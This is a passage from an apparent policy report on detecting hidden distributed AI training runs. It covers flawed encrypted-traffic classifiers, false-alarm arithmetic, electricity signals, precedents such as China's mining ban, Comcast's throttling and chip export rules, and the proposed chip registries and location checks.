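Wickramasinghe, Shaghaghi and colleagues (2025), in *SoK: Decoding the Enigma of Encrypted Network Traffic Classifiers*, examined the collections that many of these studies share. Much of the supposedly encrypted traffic had no encryption at all:

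| Collection | Share of sessions without encryption |
|---|---|
| ISCXVPN2016 (virtual private networks and ordinary use) | 98.9% |
| USTC-TFC2016 (malicious and ordinary traffic) | 94.7% |
| ISCXTor2016 (the Tor anonymity network and ordinary use) | 89.3% |
| Cross-Platform Application (mobile apps) | 69.7% |

By contrast, more than 93 per cent of pages opened in Google's Chrome browser in October 2024 used encryption. A classifier that learned from the old collections could read text that a provider would not see today. With TLS 1.3, the current standard for web encryption, an observer can learn nothing from an encrypted message itself except its length.

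Wickramasinghe and colleagues also ran 348 experiments in which they hid parts of the data from leading classifiers. They found that many design choices made the classifiers more likely to memorise accidental details, such as counters that start at a random number in each session. They concluded that such classifiers do well on test data but fail to generalise to real networks.

They published a new collection, CipherSpectrum, to provide better data. A later audit of 14 collections, *SoK: How Are Flows Labeled?* (2026), found a shortcut in it too. The recordings still contain the name of the website the user contacted, which browsers often send unencrypted at the start of a session. A simple rule that uses only this name is 95 per cent accurate, compared with about 2 per cent for guessing. In another collection, using the destination address alone gives 62 per cent accuracy, compared with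 0.3 per cent for guessing. The audit also describes a detector of malicious traffic whose developers used ordinary web browsing to represent unknown attacks.

*Beyond Measurement Metrics* (2026) warns of the same problem in the collection of virtual private network traffic, where some connection identifiers appear with only one application. Removing the obvious addresses from the data is therefore not enough to make a test fair.

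These reviews do not rule out recognising training. Wickramasinghe and colleagues studied only classifiers that read the raw bytes of messages, whereas a search for training nodes would use the size and timing of messages. The lesson about testing still applies, because if researchers recorded training on one set of machines and household traffic on another, a classifier could score almost perfectly by learning to recognise the machines. A trustworthy test would use connections, providers and training methods that the classifier had never encountered, and accuracy figures from existing datasets are a poor guide to the result.

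### Studies of training traffic

Two studies have examined real training traffic, both in federated learning, in which separate devices train a shared model on their own data and send updates to a central server. Shuvo and Hossain (2025), in *Fingerprinting Deep Learning Models via Network Traffic Patterns in Federated Learning*, tried to infer the type of model from the size, direction and timing of packets. They compared convolutional networks, which are common in image recognition, with recurrent networks, which process sequences such as sensor readings.

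One classifier labelled all 23 test recordings correctly, and two others got 22 right. But the server and all the devices were programs on a single computer, so the traffic never crossed a real network. With only 23 test recordings, the top classifier's true error rate could still be as high as about 12 per cent.

A more realistic follow-up, *FLARE* (Shuvo, Hossain and colleagues, 2025), connected a small Nvidia computer, a Windows laptop and a MacBook to a server by Wi-Fi and recorded the traffic at the access point. From about five minutes of traffic, the system identified the type of model with an F1 score of over 98 per cent when it had encountered every type before, and up to 91 per cent when it had not. This score combines the share of identifications that are correct with the share of true cases that the system finds.

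The results suggest that encryption does not hide the timing and volume of training traffic. They do not show that a provider could detect training in its customers' traffic, because the main task was to tell one kind of training from another. The observer at the access point could also separate the devices in the room, while a provider usually sees a household's combined traffic. The models were also tiny. ResNet18, one of the image models, has about 12 million parameters, so each update is about 47 megabytes. A compressed Covenant-72B update is about 40 times as large.

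Shuvo and colleagues mention that someone who has recognised training on a connection could delay the run by slowing that connection at well-chosen moments. A regulator could in principle do this instead of capping every customer's bandwidth, but each false alarm would slow an innocent customer's connection.

In both studies, the people running the training made no attempt to hide it. Rahman and Tajdari's *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) reports a more demanding test, using readings from the chips themselves. Of its 152 workloads, 59 were training runs disguised as something else. A convincing study of network traffic would need a similar share of operators trying to hide their training, as well as many thousands of ordinary consumer connections.

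### False alarms across 100 million lines

Suppose a country has 100 million lines, of which 1,000 serve training nodes. A detector recognises 99 per cent of the nodes and gives a false alarm on only 0.1 per cent of the other lines, which would be an excellent result by the standards of the studies above. It would find 990 nodes but also flag about 100,000 innocent customers, so just under 1 per cent of its alarms would be real.

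In general, with L lines, n nodes, a detection rate d and a false-alarm rate f,

share of alarms that are real = n × d / (n × d + (L − n) × f)

Raising the detection rate to 100 per cent would catch only ten more nodes and hardly change the share of alarms that are real, which depends almost entirely on f. For that share to reach half, the detector could make only one false alarm per 100,000 innocent lines. If the country contained a single run of 34 nodes, the size that Rahman estimates for 10^25 FLOP at 100 Mbps, the rate would have to be about one in three million.

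Small tests cannot establish such rates. To be 95 per cent confident that the false-alarm rate is below f, a researcher must test about 3/f innocent lines and get no false alarms. That means 3,000 lines for a rate of 0.1 per cent and 300,000 for a rate of one in 100,000. Shuvo and Hossain had 23 recordings, all of training.

The period a false-alarm rate covers matters just as much. The example assumes 0.1 per cent per line for the whole search. A detector with the same rate for every five-minute stretch would examine 8,640 stretches a month and produce eight or nine false alarms on each line. To avoid this, it would have to combine evidence from many stretches before raising an alarm. That works well if errors are random, but a camera company whose traffic looks like a training node's one day will probably look the same the next.

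Simple metering performs nearly as well as the detector in the example. About 0.23 per cent of American cable customers move more than 5 TB a month, so flagging all of them would produce about 230,000 alarms on 100 million similar lines, a little over twice as many as the detector. This rule would find any node that moved 26 TB, without machine learning or any record of whom customers communicate with. A classifier would need a false-positive rate far below 0.1 per cent to justify the additional surveillance.

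Inspectors could follow up 100,000 alarms, but sending two of them to each address for half a day would occupy more than 400 people for a year. Nearly all of the visits would be to customers who had done nothing wrong, and a court might hesitate to approve a search when fewer than one in a hundred alarms is correct.

### Electricity use as a second signal

A second kind of evidence could remove most of the false alarms if it were independent of network traffic. Electricity use is the clearest candidate, because training keeps chips busy for weeks. At Scher and Thiergart's figure of about 1,000 H100s per megawatt, a node of 16 would draw roughly 16 kilowatts, more than ten times the average for an American home.

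In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) looked for a rhythm in power use, which is more specific to training than high consumption. Chips that train together produce this rhythm because they compute and exchange results at every step. In simulated data-centre readings, the method recognised at least 96 per cent of training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. The most effective disguise hid training in up to 73 per cent of five-minute observations, but over a whole day the method still caught at least 87 per cent of disguised runs, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent. In small training tests, the same disguise required 93 to 267 per cent more compute to reach the same quality.

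The table applies the 96 and 1 per cent figures to lines that the traffic detector has already flagged. In one row, high electricity use is more common among the false alarms than elsewhere.

| Nodes in the country | Evidence | Nodes found | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Traffic only | 990 | 100,000 | 1% |
| 1,000 | Traffic and electricity, independent errors | 950 | 1,000 | 49% |
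| 1,000 | Traffic and electricity, 20% of false alarms also fail the electricity test | 950 | 20,000 | 5% |
| 34 | Traffic only | 34 | 100,000 | 0.03% |
| 34 | Traffic and electricity, independent errors | 32 | 1,000 | 3% |

If the two signals' errors were independent, adding the second would miss 40 of the nodes but remove 99 per cent of the false alarms. Inspectors would have 1,950 places to visit, and about half the visits would find a node. But the errors are probably not independent, because the customers who upload terabytes a month include offices with their own servers, film studios and small data centres, and many of these also use a lot of electricity. If the second signal also flagged a fifth of the false alarms, 19 out of 20 visits would again find no node.

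The 1 per cent figure may also be too low for ordinary premises. Kimpson and colleagues measured it against AI inference in a simulated data centre, without ovens, lifts or car chargers on the same supply. Their method needs at least two readings a second. A meter that reports every half hour is 3,600 times too slow, and would show only high, steady consumption, not the rhythm of training.

The electrical rhythm inside a node has one advantage over network traffic as evidence, because low-communication training should leave it largely intact. A node that synchronises rarely still performs every inner step, and its chips still work together at each one. An additional 16 kilowatts is hard to hide in a home but easy to hide in a workshop or an office building, and Rahman expects nodes below the registration limit to escape electrical and thermal detection. A volunteer's single graphics card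 uses a few hundred watts, too little to stand out even in a home.

Measurements at the chip are more accurate. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded 23.4 hours of a chip's supply current with a sensor coil. A model that had learned only from permitted work flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the intervals in which the chip was training, including training disguised in five different ways. However, if the operator secretly trained during the initial recording, the monitor could later miss hidden training without any sign of a fault. An inspector could use the method to confirm a suspicion about a machine they have access to, but could not attach a sensor to chips whose location is unknown.

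Rahman points out that even a regulator who has found a node might be unable to prove that it belongs to a distributed run. Sixteen H100s in an office are lawful even under the proposed treaty, and heavy traffic and a high electricity bill show only that they are in use. To prove a violation, investigators would need the model and the training records on the machine, or evidence from the other nodes.

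## Earlier attempts to enforce rules through network limits

No government is known to have capped or searched consumer connections to stop AI training. The closest precedents are China's 2021 ban on cryptocurrency mining, the internet provider Comcast's interference with file sharing in 2007 and 2008, and an American export rule of October 2022 that limited the speed of links between chips. Three cases are too few to show how often such measures work, especially as these became well known partly because people evaded them or complained about them. A network rule that quietly succeeded would have left fewer records. None of the cases had a comparison group, so nobody knows how much mining, file sharing or training would have happened without the restriction.

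### China's ban on cryptocurrency mining

Bitcoin miners compete to solve a numerical puzzle by making huge numbers of guesses. The winner adds the next batch of transactions to a shared ledger and earns new coins. A single miner rarely wins, so many join a mining pool, which hands out the work and divides the rewards. Their machines stay in contact with the pool's servers. In *Under the Dark*, Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2023) call the pools a central hub for mining and therefore a prime target for regulators.

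China once had more than 75 per cent of the Bitcoin network's computing power, according to research cited in Huanqiu's *密织防范网络,淘汰虚拟货币“挖矿”*, a Chinese news article from January 2022. Provinces were already closing mines by the summer of 2021. In June, Sichuan named 26 suspected mining projects and said it would shut down those it confirmed, according to China Daily's *Sichuan targets virtual currency mining* (2021). In September, eleven national bodies issued a joint notice against mining. According to Huanqiu, electricity officials looked for abnormal consumption, telecoms officials looked for mining traffic, banks looked for unusual payments, and market regulators checked company registrations.

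In October, Jiangsu province reported that its network monitoring had found 4,502 internet addresses involved in cryptocurrency mining and 136.77 Mbps of traffic connected with mining pools, according to Forkast, a cryptocurrency news site. Huanqiu reports that the mining used 260,000 kilowatt-hours of electricity a day. About a fifth of the addresses belonged to public institutions, according to Fortune (2021).

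The traffic averages about 0.03 Mbps per address. That is a sixth of what the average American cable customer uploads, and less than a thousandth of the traffic of a training node that averages 40 Mbps. A bandwidth cap would not have hindered these miners, and a search for heavy users would not have found them.

Analysts recognise cryptocurrency mining by where the traffic goes and what protocol it uses. Zhou, Dong and colleagues (2022), in *Research on the behavior monitoring of virtual currency mining Trojan*, describe matching traffic against mining protocols and lists of known addresses. *Detection and Practice of Cryptomining Behavior Based on Deep Packet Inspection* reports that a similar system at a Chinese university's internet gateway detected and blocked mining in real time. Shi, Sun and colleagues (2024) write in *A Two-Stage Encrypted Cryptomining Traffic Detection Mechanism in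 Campus Network* that address lists go out of date and inspection usually fails on encrypted mining traffic, so such systems miss some miners and wrongly flag other users.

Inspections in Zhejiang province tested how accurate the alarms were. The province linked 184 addresses at 77 public bodies to suspected mining, and visits confirmed 119 of the addresses, at 20 of the bodies, according to Forkast. Nearly two thirds of the flagged addresses were confirmed, but only about a quarter of the flagged organisations. Some of the others may have stopped mining before the inspectors arrived. Even a confirmed address did not prove an offence, because the machine could have been infected with mining software. Zhejiang's wider inspections found 34 state-owned bodies that had mined deliberately and 32 that had infected machines, Forkast reports.

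This rate is far better than a detector would probably achieve when searching 100 million lines for a thousand training nodes. But Zhejiang's authorities were looking for contact with known services, and these figures cover only public bodies, whose premises the authorities could easily enter.

### How much mining survived

The best estimates of Chinese mining capacity come from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022), which uses location data from several large pools. China's reported share of the network fell to zero in July and August 2021, jumped to 22.3 per cent in September, and was 21.1 per cent in January 2022. Despite the slightly smaller share, Chinese capacity rose between September and January because the whole network was growing. It went from about 30 exahashes per second (an exahash is 10^18 guesses) to about 40 while provinces were announcing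 their monitoring results.

The drop to zero probably never happened. The Cambridge researchers doubt that miners could have built so much hidden capacity in one month, and think that many kept mining and hid their location until they felt safer. Hidden locations also distort the later figures, though probably less. At most, the data indicate that a large underground industry survived the ban for at least seven months.

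Jiangsu's monitoring apparently found very little of China's mining. Forkast puts the computing power behind the 4,502 addresses at just over 10 petahashes per second, about a three-thousandth of the Cambridge estimate for China in September. The comparison is rough because some machines were probably mining other currencies, whose guesses are not equivalent, and because other provinces had far more mining than Jiangsu. Still, if thirty provinces had each found as much, together they would have found only 1 per cent of the estimated total.

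The Chinese security company Qihoo 360 found a much higher number, an average of 109,000 mining addresses active each day in November 2021, many on home broadband, according to Cryptonewz's *Chinese Cybersecurity Firm Qihoo 360 Says It Has Built Crypto Mining Monitoring* (2021). The company was promoting its own monitoring software, so it had a commercial reason to present the problem as large.

Closing big sites seems to have mattered more than searching for addresses. Inner Mongolia shut 45 projects in the first nine months of 2021, for a theoretical saving of 6.58 billion kilowatt-hours a year, according to Huanqiu. The average project thus used about one and a half times as much electricity as all of Jiangsu's flagged addresses. Yunnan expected to save another 2 billion kilowatt-hours a year by stopping small hydroelectric stations from supplying miners illegally. The national notice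 also added 0.30 yuan per kilowatt-hour to miners' electricity prices, and Hainan set the surcharge at 0.80 yuan. In 2022 Shanghai told data centre operators to sign pledges not to mine, and those who broke them would face higher electricity prices and damage to their credit records, according to the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's *关于签署不参与虚拟货币“挖矿”行为信用承诺书的通知* (2022).

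Huanqiu reports that China had almost no large mines left by the end of 2021. That is compatible with the Cambridge figures if the remaining mines were small, and the Cambridge researchers name scattered small sites and off-grid electricity among the main ways of hiding. Officials also had a reason to report success. Xinhua's *China to tighten clampdown on virtual currency mining* (2021) says the government assessed their performance partly on whether they prevented new mining projects.

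Traffic records were most useful when they led to in-person inspections. The Block, another cryptocurrency news site, relays accounts from small miners whose internet providers phoned them about suspected mining and then sent staff to check. The People's Bank of China likewise told provinces to combine online monitoring with offline inspection in its September 2021 *Notice on Further Preventing and Resolving the Risks of Virtual Currency Trading*.

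### Comcast and peer-to-peer file sharing

File sharing resembles distributed training more closely than mining does, because the participants send one another large amounts of data. In BitTorrent, the best-known system, each computer downloads pieces of a file from many others and uploads the pieces it already has. The FCC's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2008) describes how Comcast, then the second-largest American broadband provider, interfered with these uploads. Its equipment used deep packet inspection, which reads the contents of messages as well as their addresses, to count the file-sharing uploads in each area. When there were too many, it ended some of them with forged "reset" messages, which computers normally use to close a faulty connection. It sent these to both computers, and neither user could tell that they came from Comcast.

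Customers noticed in 2007, and the Associated Press and a digital rights group confirmed the practice with their own tests. Comcast first denied it, then said that it intervened only when the network was congested, and finally admitted that it did so at any time of day and whatever the overall level of congestion. Estimates of how many uploads it stopped vary widely:

| Source of the estimate | Uploads that Comcast cut off |
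|---|---|
| Comcast | About 10% of file-sharing connections |
| Robert Topolski, a customer who ran repeated tests | About 40% of BitTorrent connections; all attempts on Gnutella, another system |
| Max Planck Institute | 20% to 80% of BitTorrent connections, depending on the time of day |

The interruptions were often short. In Comcast's own tests, 80 per cent of the uploads it cut off restarted within a minute. If that rate was typical, then by Comcast's figures about 2 per cent of all uploads had a longer interruption, or up to 16 per cent by the highest independent estimate. Some users, however, waited hours or days for a file.

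A minute's delay would barely affect a replica that trains for 20 minutes between synchronisations. It would do more harm to a pipeline, whose nodes exchange messages constantly, though the software could send the work to another node. To stop training, a provider would have to keep breaking the connections until the nodes stopped reconnecting, whereas Comcast was only trying to reduce congestion.

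Comcast's equipment detected the file-sharing protocol without checking whether the file was lawful. The FCC's examples of disrupted transfers include an update to the game World of Warcraft, open-source software and recordings from wax cylinders. A filter for training traffic would have the same problem if nodes exchanged updates by an ordinary method. In the Covenant-72B run, nodes used commercial cloud storage, which many businesses also depend on.

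In August 2008 the FCC ruled against Comcast by three votes to two. It imposed no fine but ordered the company to disclose its methods within 30 days and end the practice by the end of the year, a deadline Comcast said it had already set for itself. Free Press, the campaign group behind the complaint, said in *Comcast Confirms Internet Blocking, Offers Details of New Proposal* that Comcast's replacement system did not target particular kinds of content. Comcast also challenged the order in court. The appeals court issued its opinion on 6 April 2010, according to the docket in Justia's *Comcast Corporation v. FCC*, and set the order aside because the FCC had not shown that it had the authority to make it.

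The legal outcome is weak evidence about a training rule, because Comcast acted secretly for its own reasons, while a provider enforcing such a rule would be acting under a statute. The case is better evidence that large-scale interference does not stay secret. Within months, customers with no special access worked out what Comcast was doing, and a developer whose nodes kept losing their connections would have a stronger reason to investigate.

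### The export rule on links between chips

In October 2022 the American government restricted the sale of advanced chips to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) covered chips that passed a performance threshold and could also exchange data with other chips at a total of 600 gigabytes per second or more in both directions (ArentFox Schiff, *Summary of ECCN Changes*, 2022). A very fast chip with slower links was still legal to export.

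Export Compliance Daily reports that Nvidia designed the A800 and H800 to comply with the rule. The H800 is a version of the H100 with slower links. It exchanges data with other chips in the same machine at a total of 400 gigabytes per second (200 in each direction), compared with 900 for the H100. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, trained its best-known model on H800s. Its paper *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) puts the achievable speed at about 160 gigabytes per second in each direction. Each network link between machines provided 50 gigabytes per second, or about 40 in practice.

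DeepSeek changed both the model and the training software to suit these links. DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which means that many of its layers contain specialised subnetworks, called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. For each token the model chooses 8 of 256 experts, as well as one that every token uses. If the 8 chosen experts were on 8 different machines, the token's data would have to cross the network between machines 8 times. DeepSeek put the experts in 8 groups of 32, with one group per machine, and limited how many machines each token could visit. A machine that receives a token passes it on to its other chips over the faster internal links. If t is the time needed to send a token's data to one machine, then

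time on the network between machines = M × t

where M is the number of machines visited instead of the number of experts used. With all 8 experts on four machines, for example, the network traffic would be halved.

DeepSeek also overlapped communication with computation so that the chips spent less time waiting. But according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip handled communication, which left 15 per cent fewer for training. The export rule did not cause all of that loss, because communication can also take up processing units on chips with faster links. DeepSeek also did not use tensor parallelism, the method that needs the most communication. Avraham and colleagues attribute this choice to the H800's reduced link speed.

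The American government dropped the link-speed criterion before DeepSeek-V3 appeared. In October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security wrote in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* that chips outside the 2022 limits could provide "nearly comparable AI model training capability" to the restricted ones. The new rule restricted data-centre chips above the performance threshold whatever their link speed. It also added a limit based on performance density, roughly performance per unit of chip area, so that buyers could not simply combine more of the smaller chips. The bureau confirmed in its press release that the rule removed "interconnect bandwidth" as a parameter, although in the rule itself it told one commenter that the parameter was kept.

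In October 2022, the United States restricted exports to China of chips that combined high computing performance with high interconnect bandwidth. Nvidia then sold the A800 and H800 there, with bandwidth reduced to stay under the limit. In October 2023, the US replaced the bandwidth limit with new criteria that officials expected to cover both chips, but by then the original rule had been in force for a year. The chips already sold remained useful long afterward. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on H800s and published its report on the model in December 2024.

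DeepSeek's success shows that developers can engineer their way around a loose bandwidth limit inside a data centre, but tighter limits might still work. The export rule led Nvidia to reduce the speed of the links by a little over half, and the remaining 200 gigabytes per second is still about 28,000 times the average American upload speed. Scher and Thiergart's proposed limit of 1 Mbps between pods is 1.6 million times slower than the H800's links. The training experiments bear on whether developers could also work around a 10 Mbps household cap. No one outside DeepSeek knows how much cheaper or better the model would have been with H100s.

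### How a hidden training run compares

| | Mining ban | Comcast | Chip-link rule | Hidden training run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What identified the activity | Contact with known pools; mining protocols | File-sharing protocols | Chip specifications | Heavy two-way traffic, with no standard destination or protocol |
| Who took part | Thousands of addresses in one province | Customers of one provider | A few chip makers and their buyers | A few dozen nodes for 10^25 FLOP at 100 Mbps, on Rahman's estimate |
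| How they adapted | Moved abroad or hid in small sites | Most broken connections restarted | Nvidia changed its chips and DeepSeek its training | Less frequent or smaller exchanges |
| Other evidence | Electricity use and inspections | None needed | Sales and licensing records | Chip purchases, electricity use, informers |

Mining and file sharing were easier to recognise than secret training would be, because the participants had to use a common protocol to work with strangers. Public training projects have the same weakness. Pluralis-8B admitted contributors through a single service run by a company, which a government could block much as it could block a mining pool. The nodes of a secret run belong to one developer, who does not need a public service or a known protocol.

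A partly effective mining ban was worth having because China could miss many small miners and still save a great deal of electricity. However, finding most of the world's hidden nodes would not be enough to enforce a treaty that forbids even one large training run if the rest belonged to a single working network. Still, one discovered node could lead investigators to the owner of the whole run, whereas a miner who is caught loses only their own machines.

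Those affected adapted fastest where the rule depended on a technical threshold. Nvidia only had to make a chip with slower links, and the government took a year to change the criterion. A speed or volume cap would face the same problem, since a new compression method can spread as software, with no chip to manufacture. The miners adapted more slowly and at greater expense, because they had to move their machines or find new premises. Even so, the Bitcoin network's total computing power had nearly returned to its pre-ban level by December 2021, according to the Cambridge research.

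China's enforcement relied heavily on electricity, which would help less against a small training network. The table uses the Chinese figures and the estimate of 16 kilowatts for a node of 16 H100s.

| | Average electricity use |
|---|---|
| One mining project closed in Inner Mongolia | 16,700 kW |
| All 4,502 addresses flagged in Jiangsu | 10,800 kW |
| One flagged address in Jiangsu | 2.4 kW |
| One training node of 16 H100s | 16 kW |
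| A run of 34 such nodes | 540 kW |

A node uses nearly seven times as much electricity as the average address in Jiangsu. The whole run, however, uses a twentieth as much as the mining found in the province and a thirtieth as much as a typical mine in Inner Mongolia. Spread over 34 sites, the run would not strain a local grid. Inspectors would also have more to prove than they did in China, where a machine's connection to a mining pool was direct evidence of mining, even if its owner was the victim of a virus.

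## Policy assessments of national borders and alternative measures

Rahman, who has compared the options most fully, advises governments to look for the chips, the money and the people behind a hidden run instead of its traffic. The comparison grades six measures by how well each would work "if implemented", and by how much it would burden people who are not training anything:

| Measure | Against private developers | Against states | Burden on others | Recommended |
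|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bandwidth caps | High | Low | Extreme | No |
| Traffic monitoring by internet providers | Very low | Very low | Medium | No |
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Whistleblower programmes | High | Low | Very low | Yes |
| Memory threshold | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Short-notice inspections | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |

These grades are judgements, and Rahman attaches no numbers to them. The "high" for caps assumes that the developer is stuck with a slow line. In the simulator, going from 100 to 30 Mbps makes a run about four times as expensive. Elsewhere in the paper, Rahman calls caps "likely ineffective" because Rahman thinks a government could not keep the developer on a slow line, partly because there are too many broadband customers to audit. The "extreme" burden grade applies to slowing nearly everyone's connection, and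 a monthly allowance of several terabytes would deserve a milder grade.

Rahman is more lenient with the registry. Most chips now in use lack location checks, so a registry with such checks would also do badly if judged on whether a government could enforce it today. The better argument for preferring it is that it burdens owners of specialised chips rather than everybody with an internet connection.

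Monitoring gets the lowest ratings because analysts cannot read encrypted traffic, and a training node has enough spare bandwidth on an average American connection to vary its traffic pattern without slowing the training. Simple metering could still identify the heaviest users, so "very low" seems too harsh a rating for monitoring's ability to detect a node, but about right for its ability to tell one apart from lawful heavy users. Rahman acknowledges that more research might change this assessment.

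### Runs that cross borders

If the nodes are in several countries, each internet provider sees only its own end of the traffic between them. Even within one country, companies would have to share information to spot a training run divided among them, and Kryś and colleagues think that work on customer identity checks and workload monitoring is moving too slowly. Across borders, governments would have to agree to exchange records that many of them protect by law.

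Partial cooperation between countries reduces a training run's compute by less than the share of nodes it closes. Suppose a developer spreads the 34 nodes of Rahman's 10^25 FLOP run evenly over five countries, and four of them find and close their share before training starts. In the simulation, the roughly seven remaining nodes reach 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP of local-equivalent compute in two years. That is a third of what all 34 would have reached, rather than a fifth, because a smaller group of replicas wastes less compute. It is still more than three times the limit in the treaty that Scher and colleagues propose. Two nodes, costing $1.6 million, are enough to exceed that limit.

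A developer in a country outside the agreement doesn't need small sites or household connections, since it can put the chips in one building with fast links, and no cap or monitoring programme elsewhere would affect it. Hiding nodes behind consumer connections makes sense only where the government enforces the rules. A government that joined the agreement and then sheltered its own developer could exempt the sites from a cap and tell its providers to ignore them, which is presumably why Rahman rates both network measures so low against states. Only other countries' inspectors and intelligence services could then expose the run.

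Volunteer networks pose a different problem. Kryś and colleagues contrast them with openly published models, which anyone can download but which need specialised chips, usually in large clusters, to run at scale. A government can intervene at those clusters. If one country disconnected some members of a true peer-to-peer network, the rest would reorganise without them, so other countries would have to act too.

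The United States has recently tried to address the problem of national borders by attaching conditions to chips. A rule in force since 19 November 2026 is meant to stop companies from getting round limits on chip shipments by renting computing power in third countries, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026). Suppliers need a licence for chips going into any data centre in the world that gives companies based in China, or in certain other countries, access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance. That is about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

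The limit also applies to "linked data centers" combined. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes these as facilities networked to share resources and balance workloads as a unified whole. The summary mentions no minimum link speed, whereas the 2023 executive order counted only machines in a single building with very fast connections. But the 34-node run has about 540 H100-equivalents, or 8.6 million units, so it would stay under the limit even if officials counted every node.

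The rule relies more on paperwork than on detection. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that exporters have to keep records of how foreign data centres check their customers, and that chips already installed abroad can come under the rule if their use changes. The rule's legal basis is uncertain. The law firm WilmerHale points out in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) that the bureau used to advise that its regulations did not cover providing computing capacity, and had supported a bill to give it that authority. A court struck down the FCC's order against Comcast over a similar question of legal authority.

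### Chip registries and location checks

Under a registry, owners of AI chips would report when they acquire, transfer or scrap them. Rahman expects this to work especially well against distributed runs, because they use computing power less efficiently and so need more chips than runs in a data centre. MIRI also expects a treaty's members to locate so many of the existing chips at the start that anyone cheating would have little opportunity to set some aside.

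A registry that covered 99 per cent of the world's stock, which Epoch AI estimates at 15.7 million H100-equivalents, would leave out 157,000, enough for nearly 290 networks of 34 nodes. The missing chips would have many owners, so no single developer could collect them all, but one network would need only a third of a per cent of them. The registry would have to cover 99.997 per cent of the stock to leave too few chips for even one such network. In the simulator, a 10 Mbps cap raises a run's needs to 49,300 H100-equivalents. If that were right, covering 99.7 per cent would be enough. A tight cap would therefore make a registry much more useful, although the simulated figure is probably too high.

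Location checks would show whether registered chips are where their owners claim. In the usual design, a trusted server sends a challenge to the chip, which answers with a secret key that only it holds. The server times the reply:

greatest possible distance = signal speed × reply time / 2

Light travels through fibre at about 200,000 kilometres per second, so a chip that answers a server within 10 milliseconds is at most about 1,000 kilometres from it. Measurements from several servers can narrow the area. An owner can delay the reply but cannot speed it up, so a distant chip can't appear to be nearby. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains that deliberate delays would make the possible area suspiciously large.

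This suits export control, where the question is usually which country a chip is in. It is less suited to finding small sites within one country, because even a reply within one millisecond only places the chip within a radius of 100 kilometres, which is too coarse to reliably distinguish an office from a registered data centre across town.

Rahman suggests that a large number of chips going silent would warn the authorities, but ordinary breakdowns would make this harder to notice. At the failure rate Meta reported for its Llama 3.1 training run, 15.7 million chips would have around 7,500 failures a day. Many of those chips would soon be working again, but the authorities would notice 540 that stayed silent only if somebody followed up each case with the owner.

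The secret keys are another weak point. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (2026) warns that someone with physical access to a chip might extract its key, and proposes identifying each chip by its hardware characteristics instead. Cost is less of an obstacle. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* cites an estimate from the think tank IAPS of 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 each a year, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. IAPS considers a software-only version feasible and fairly cheap, and its *Location Verification for AI Chips* recommends combining the checks with a central registry.

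CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, is more guarded in *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026. The report prefers timed checks backed by physical inspections to other methods of verifying location. It expects these checks to produce leads and raise smugglers' costs, but finds that their shortcomings have had too little attention. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* goes further, arguing that tracking would burden honest companies while smuggling networks continued to operate. That objection is stronger against location checks alone than against a registry, since a registry gives investigators a last known owner to question.

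The biggest gap is the chips that manufacturers have already sold. Rahman says engineers cannot add the proposed mechanisms to chips that lack suitable built-in software, so the gap will last as long as those chips remain useful. A developer could also mix old, unregistered chips with new ones, since recent training methods can use different types of hardware together.

On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require companies outside the United States that mainly rent out AI chips (neoclouds) to use Fleet Intelligence, its tool for verifying where chips are, but it gave no date for the requirement. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the tool already monitors more than 100,000 chips. That is well under 1 per cent of the world's stock. According to *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), from the Italian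 technology site TecnoAndroid, the tool works with the H100's generation and the two after it, but only the newer two can prove their identity cryptographically. A developer who keeps its own chips in small offices is not a neocloud, so it would not have to install the tool.

Congress may soon go further with the Chip Security Act, which would make the Commerce Department require a location or inventory check for advanced chips sent abroad. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that leaders of both houses had agreed by early December to add it to the annual defence bill, which had not yet passed. In March the Semiconductor Industry Association had called such tracking "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Nvidia, a member of the association, privately told a congressman that it could do such tracking, according to Newsroom America's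 *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia's November announcement also weakens the association's objection for recent chips.

The act would do little about hidden nodes inside the United States, because it concerns exports. Rehman (2026) also notes in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the version a House committee passed in March gives the department up to a year to impose the requirement. Neither the act nor the November rule provides for capping consumer connections or searching their traffic.

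### A limit on memory

The treaty's registration limit of 16 H100-equivalents is based only on computing speed. Some older chips have a lot of memory for their speed, so a node can stay below the limit with 4,000 GB of fast memory, more than three times the 1,280 GB in 16 H100s. Memory determines how large a model one node can hold, so MIRI has amended its draft to require registration above 1,280 GB as well.

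Rahman estimates that the change would cut the largest model a single unregistered node can train from 240 billion parameters to about 91 billion. The developer would have to train a smaller model for too long or split a larger one among several nodes, and both are inefficient. The cost of reaching 10^25 FLOP would rise by roughly 50 per cent, from about $31 million to $46 million. In an earlier summary, MIRI said the cost would nearly double.

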